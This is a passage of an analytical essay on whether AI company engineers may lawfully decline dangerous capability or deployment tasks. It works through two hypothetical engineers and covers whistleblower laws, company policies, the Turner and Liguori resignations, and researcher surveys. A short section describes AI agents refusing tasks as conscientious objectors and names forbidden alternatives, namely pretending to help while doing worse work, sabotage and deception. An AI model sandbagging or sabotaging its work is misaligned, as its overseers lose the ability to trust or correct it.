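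Leverage may also have fallen less than these accounts suggest, and the 2026 protest may simply have been much smaller. The open letter had between a seventh and a quarter as many signatures as the one in 2018, although the company's workforce had roughly doubled. Google's employees can still organise in large numbers despite the closed mailing lists. In July 2026 more than 4,500 signed a petition asking for voluntary departures before any layoffs and for guaranteed severance, according to TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026). Perhaps fewer employees now object to military work, or those who object are more worried about losing their jobs.

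DeepMind's researchers may be in a stronger position than most of their colleagues. Union supporters told Steinhorn that the London office had had no layoffs in years, that the company worried about people leaving, and that the technology changed too quickly for it to train replacements easily. The supporters have an interest in saying so, but their argument fits the table above, since a refusal achieves most when few substitutes remain. They also wanted to win union recognition soon, before the company could say that AI could do their work.

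## Whether AI researchers may decline dangerous capability and deployment work

Tess and Ruth are invented engineers at two large AI companies in California. Tess's manager gives her a capability task, which is to scale up a model's training run to about ten times as much computing power. The safety team needs ten more days to finish a planned evaluation of whether the current version can help someone make a biological weapon. Ruth's manager gives her a deployment task, which is to release a finished model without the filter that stops it from helping with cyberattacks, because the filter also blocks many harmless requests from programmers. Both engineers decline in writing, give their reasons, and offer to do other work.

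### What existing law would do for them

Neither woman could rely on the American right to refuse dangerous work. Both act in good faith and have asked their employers to fix the problem, but they would probably fail the other conditions. They work in offices, so the danger threatens other people. A court might doubt that anyone could reasonably fear death or serious injury from a model whose evaluation is unfinished. Both companies could offer safe alternative work. Tess also has a few days to complain to an agency, although workplace inspectors do not examine AI models. British law would require serious and imminent danger, which neither could easily show.

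Researchers who refuse work have a better chance of legal protection if the work is unlawful. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and can turn a company's own promise into a legal duty. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), certain developers of frontier models, the most powerful kind, must publish a safety framework on their website and post a report before they release a new model. The largest developers must also comply with their own frameworks. If Tess's company promised in its framework to finish this evaluation before scaling up, starting the run early would break state law. Section 1102.5(c) of the Labor Code would then bar the company from punishing her for refusing.

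The company could avoid this by rewriting the framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so the company might drop the promise and start the run the same week. Ruth would need a similar promise about the filter, or evidence that the company's report misdescribes the model's safeguards. If the company accurately reports that the model has no such filter, and the framework doesn't require one, releasing the model probably breaks no law.

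New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, would help them more. Since 2022 it has forbidden employers to punish someone for refusing to take part in an activity that she reasonably believes is unlawful or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The table shows how much the engineer's protection depends on where she works if SB 53 applies to the company.

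| State | If the framework requires the evaluation or filter | If no rule requires it |
|---|---|---|
| California | Protects her if the task would actually break the law | Does not protect her |
| New York | Protects her if she reasonably believes the task is unlawful | Protects her if she reasonably believes it poses a substantial and specific public danger |
| New Jersey | Protects her if she reasonably believes the task is unlawful | May protect her if she can point to a clear public policy |
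| Texas | Does not protect her, unless the task is a crime | Does not protect her |

If Ruth had test results in which the unfiltered model wrote working attacks, she would have a stronger claim than Tess under the New York rule. Tess can cite only an unfinished test, so a court may not regard the danger as specific. A professional code would help either of them little, since neither holds a licence.

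An appeal to conscience would probably fail in the United States, because both objections rest on technical risk rather than anything like a religious belief. A British tribunal might call them opinions that better evidence could change, and Tess's is such an opinion. A German court would be more open to them, but each woman would have to show that she considered the moral rule binding and did not merely disagree with her manager's technical judgement. Tess also joined a company whose business is training ever larger models, so a judge might find the conflict foreseeable. In her favour, her objection would last only ten days, and few employers could claim they had no other work for her in that time.

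### Laws written for AI companies

Lawmakers have begun to protect people who report dangers from AI, but they have mostly left out people who decline to create them.

| Law | Does it protect reporting? | Does it protect declining work? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, for staff who deal with serious safety risks | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | It leaves this to section 740 | It leaves this to section 740 | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
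| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | No | A bill that Congress has not passed |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes, including breaches of the EU's AI Act | No | Has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |

SB 53 protects employees who disclose certain dangers or violations to regulators or their employer (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). But it covers only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Ruth probably qualifies if safeguards are part of her job. Tess may not, because she runs training jobs. California's general whistleblower rule would still protect her if she reported a violation of the law.

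The danger must also be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A biological weapon could easily cause that much harm. Ruth would have to argue that a single cyberattack could too.

According to CalMatters, large developers must let these employees report concerns anonymously when the employees believe in good faith that there is a specific and substantial danger. The company must also send the person who reported monthly updates on its investigation and give its officers and directors a quarterly summary (Greenberg Traurig, 2025). These duties make it harder for a company to ignore a warning, but Ruth's model may be in use before the first update arrives.

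The federal bill would protect a wider group, including contractors and former employees. Section 3(a) of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers people who give information to a regulator, Congress or a supervisor, or who assist an official investigation. It has no clause about refusing work. Under this text alone, an engineer would be protected for warning Congress about a release but could still be fired for refusing to carry it out. She could sue if the company fired her because of the warning, but it would say it fired her for disobedience.

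Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose to fill part of this gap by protecting anyone who refuses an order that she reasonably believes would break federal law or a state law on AI. American federal employees already have a similar right to refuse unlawful orders. The amendment would improve Tess's position in California, since an honest mistake about the framework would no longer defeat her claim, but it would not protect Ruth if no law required the filter.

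Gitau and colleagues also criticise how the bill defines a reportable danger. Unless a law has been broken, the bill would protect employees only if they report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, and an employer could point to almost any response as appropriate. Ruth's company might say that it had considered the filter and chosen to watch for misuse instead. The bill would also leave out many outside evaluators. If an independent group with no paid contract with Tess's company were running the test she is waiting for, its researchers might not be protected if they reported that the company had ignored them.

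An employee who won under the bill would get her job back and twice her lost pay. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add unvested shares, which can be a large part of a senior researcher's income, and to forbid employers from retaliating through an employee's visa. The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

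In the European Union, employees may report breaches of the AI Act to their company or to the authorities, and the Whistleblower Directive bans retaliation against them. But whether they can decline the work depends on each country's employment law. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, is not covered by the directive and has its own law protecting disclosures.

### What the companies allow

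AI companies have also said more about raising concerns than about declining work. In 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, with a hotline for reports and a ban on retaliation. Since 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, has provided for anonymous reports that the company is breaking its own rules. A Google spokesperson told the BBC that the company has channels where staff can safely raise any concern and strict policies against retaliation (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*).

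Employees who are promised protection from punishment for reporting a problem can still be required to do the work. At Anthropic, for example, someone in Tess's position could report that a run was about to start before a required evaluation. But she would need her manager's permission to stop working on the run while the company investigated, unless another rule gave her that right.

DeepMind's staff are bargaining for a right to refuse work, which suggests that Google does not already give them a clear one. The organisers told Steinhorn that they particularly want to be able to withdraw from work on technology that lets armies automate killing without restraint or helps governments conduct surveillance. A right limited to those examples would not cover Tess or Ruth, who have no complaint about the customer but think their companies are not working carefully enough.

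Google's staff also had reason to doubt that they could speak freely, because their contracts banned them from criticising the company for life. In November 2026, after researchers petitioned against the ban, Google said it would not enforce it against former employees and began removing it from new contracts, but left existing contracts unchanged, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. One employee thought an unenforceable clause served only to intimidate people.

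The objectors who became known in 2026 mostly resigned or signed petitions, and the accounts of them do not describe anyone who declined an assigned capability task and kept the job. The nine Google engineers who would not build the air gap are the closest documented parallel, but they refused work for military customers, not work that would make a model more capable. Accommodations rarely become public, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence about how often people decline.

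### Disputed risk and competition

Tess and her manager may disagree about how dangerous the run is. Suppose she thinks starting early has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and he thinks the chance is 0.1%. If she considers him as well informed as she is, she might average the two and get about 1%, which is still ten times his estimate. If the disaster would kill 1,000 people, that is about ten expected deaths, a lot to accept to save ten days.

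She can't settle the dispute by appealing to experts, because they disagree too. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance. These estimates concern the long-term effects of AI in general, so they are almost no help in judging one training run.

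Tess can reasonably reply to her manager that the evaluation exists to reduce this kind of disagreement, and that she is asking him only to wait for the evidence, not to accept her estimate. But training a model harms nobody directly, and the company will have other chances to stop before release. The main dangers in the meantime are that somebody steals the model, staff use it internally without enough safeguards, or the company becomes reluctant to stop after spending so much. She should probably offer a compromise first, such as starting the run with a written commitment to pause it if the evaluation goes badly.

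Ruth's refusal is easier to justify, because users will have the model as soon as she releases it. How firmly she should refuse depends partly on whether the company can undo the release. The company can add the filter next week if it keeps the model on its own computers, but if it lets people download the model, it can never take the copies back, and she has a much stronger reason to refuse. Her manager may be right that the filter blocks too much useful work, but if the tests show that the model makes serious attacks much easier, she would be wrong to release it without another safeguard that works about as well.

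Managers often reply that a competitor will go ahead anyway. This argument has some merit when the competitor's product would replace the company's own and do the same harm, but it is a poor answer to Ruth. Her company's model would still be unsafe if a rival released an unsafe one, and attackers would be better off with two unfiltered models to choose from than with one. A delay of a few days is also unlikely to decide which company leads the industry.

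The argument is stronger for contracts, where the customer needs only one supplier. After Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms, it went to court to challenge the resulting ban on its products (Fortune, 2026). A judge later called the government's action illegal retaliation (Turner, 2026, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*). Refusing may therefore seriously harm a company even when the law protects it.

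Turner also cites a *New York Times* report that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google in 2026 because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after staff protests. Google still got its deal. But a refusal may leave customers wary of depending on a company even eight years later, and measuring only how soon someone else did the work would miss this effect.

### Scarce researchers and departing ones

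A few AI researchers are very hard to replace. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), companies offered some of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars during a recruiting battle in 2025, and these researchers now have unusual influence over company policy. Most engineers at the same companies have far less influence.

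When Alex Turner tried to stop Google's Pentagon deal, he judged that the company would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but that ten stars, or perhaps one, could change its mind. He therefore concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner avoided building a large group of senior people because he thought Google could break it up by offering a few of them retention bonuses of, say, $15 million.

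Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, but Google signed the deal. Turner believes that Dean could have prevented it by threatening to leave. That is a guess, because nobody outside Google knows what Dean said in private or how much the company wanted the contract. In August Dean announced that he was leaving to start a company with three colleagues (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). Turner noted that no public information connected the departure to the Pentagon.

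If Tess is one of twenty people who can run such a training job, her refusal may delay the company by only an afternoon. If she is one of two, the company may have to wait for the evaluation, but it is also more likely to treat her refusal as a threat. She can make that less likely by declining only to start early and promising to run the job as soon as the evaluation results allow it.

Safety teams can also lose the careful staff they depend on. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's safeguards research team. His letter, which Gizmodo found rather vague, listed work on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on deploying those defences.

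Some of these people might stay if they were allowed to decline one task. If Ruth can refuse this release and stay on her team, she will still be there to test the next model. Meanwhile, her company could show her test results to someone with no stake in the launch date and let that person decide on the release.

### When AI does much of the work

AI systems now write most of the code at leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research, so an AI system may take over work that a person refuses. This matters most when a refusal works by causing delay. If finding and briefing another engineer took four days, the run that Tess declined would start six days before the evaluation finished instead of ten. If an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, can take over the same afternoon, her refusal barely delays the run.

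An AI agent may also never learn of her objection unless somebody includes it in the agent's instructions. Companies could require this, much as Ontario makes employers tell a second worker why the first one refused. They could also require a named person to approve every large training run and every release. An agent can write the code that starts the run, but it cannot give that approval, so a person's refusal to sign would still matter no matter how much other work the company had automated.

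Automation can also increase an engineer's responsibility. Someone who directs fifty AI agents contributes far more to a project than she did when she wrote every line herself, and fewer colleagues see the same work. If she notices a fault and says nothing, there may be nobody else to report it.

The agent itself might decline. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to refuse tasks it judges sufficiently unethical, including tasks from Anthropic, as a "conscientious objector". Claude should be open about refusing, and may not pretend to help while doing worse work, resist through deception or sabotage, or use refusals to gain wider influence. This is similar to the distinction between refusal and Engineer Y's evasion, although Claude has no job to lose. Tess should not count on Claude refusing, since it might consider the timing of an evaluation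 the company's decision, and the company could use a different model.

### What researchers say they would do

The most detailed survey evidence on whether AI researchers would decline work dates from September and October 2019. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. Of those asked, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, 20% strongly opposed surveillance work for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics.

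Zhang and colleagues asked people who opposed a kind of work what they would do if their own organisation took it on. Of those who opposed autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid working on the project, 42% said they would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing. Those who said they would resign or threaten to made up 31% of everyone asked about these weapons, which implies that about 55% of everyone asked would avoid the project.

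"Avoid" is ambiguous here. It covers both an engineer who openly tells her manager no and one who makes sure she is busy when assignments go out. Most of the opponents also said they would raise the matter with a superior, which suggests that many would have been open about avoiding the work.

Events at Google in 2026 suggest that people overestimate how far they would go. Hundreds of employees signed the letter against the Pentagon deal, but when Turner published his account in July, he knew of only one other person who had left because of it. A few more resigned later, including the DeepMind researcher Andreas Kirsch in October. The comparison is imperfect because the agreement covers many uses besides weapons, and some employees may have accepted the company's assurances about human oversight.

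Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that about 70% of AI researchers wanted more priority for safety research, close to the 68% in the 2019 survey. That does not show what they would do if a manager wanted to skip a test. In the 2024 survey of Bay Area developers, 26% said they would refuse or escalate, but the question concerned software that restricts people's freedom. None of these three surveys asked about starting a training run early or releasing a model without a safeguard. A useful survey would describe such a task, name a likely penalty, and ask separately about refusing openly, complaining, and quietly avoiding the work.

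### Why Turner and Liguori left

Turner first objected to a Google contract rather than to work he had been assigned. In January 2026, federal immigration officers killed at least two people, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to their department. His campaign soon turned to the Pentagon, which wanted AI companies to permit every lawful use of their models. He feared this would include autonomous weapons and mass profiling of citizens.

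Turner spent some of his holiday writing a 25-page proposal for Google's government contracts. It included limits on use and a review body of seven people, two of them from the cloud division that sells the services. The body could delay a deal by at most ten days. Google's chief executive could overrule its advice, but the company's AI staff would learn of this in a yearly report. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They passed him to more junior colleagues, and he never received a verdict.

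A right to decline tasks would not have given Turner what he wanted. He could have refused to adjust Gemini's safety filters for the Pentagon, a task quite like Ruth's, but he does not report that anyone asked him to. He argues that people who keep building Gemini are supporting its military uses, because Google gave up the power to restrict those uses and may not learn what they are. By that argument, he would still have been supporting them if he had refused one assignment and kept improving the model. After Google signed, he found that he could no longer work there.

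He also disputes the usual reason for staying, that conscientious people can steer a company from inside. He asks when their presence would ever secure a binding restriction if it could not secure one in this contract. The question is fair, but his own essay offers some evidence on the other side, reporting that an internal ethics review apparently led Google to stop bidding for a drone contract. People inside a company may have more success with a specific project, where they can say exactly what is wrong, than with an agreement that permits almost anything.

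Sofia Liguori's work was even further from the military. She was on a DeepMind team that looked for beneficial uses of AI, and her project was meant to help electricity grids waste less energy. While on maternity leave, she became increasingly troubled by Google's Nimbus contract with Israel. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that she returned in August 2025 and asked to discuss the contract at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. When she shared news articles in internal channels, the company deleted those whose links contained the word "genocide", citing its rules on aggressive language.

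The day after the Pentagon deal became public, Liguori stopped working by taking sick leave and holiday, and she formally resigned on 20 October. Biddle calls this a personal sick-out. She withdrew from all her work and had no objection to the electricity project itself, so this was not conscientious refusal of an assigned task. Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026) reported that she had come to see the project as "ethics washing", making the company look good while others sold its technology to armies.

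No manager could have answered that objection by reassigning Liguori, since her work was already among the most harmless in the company. An open discussion of Nimbus might have kept her there a little longer, because she saw some value in arguing from inside. But she also wrote in her resignation letter that racing to release AI agents in today's society would do more harm than good, which is an objection to much of DeepMind's business, not only its military contracts.

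Tess and Ruth want much less from their employers than Turner and Liguori did. Tess would start her run in ten days if the evaluation went well, and Ruth would release her model if it had a working filter. Their companies could satisfy them without giving up a product or a customer, so a right to decline would suit them well.
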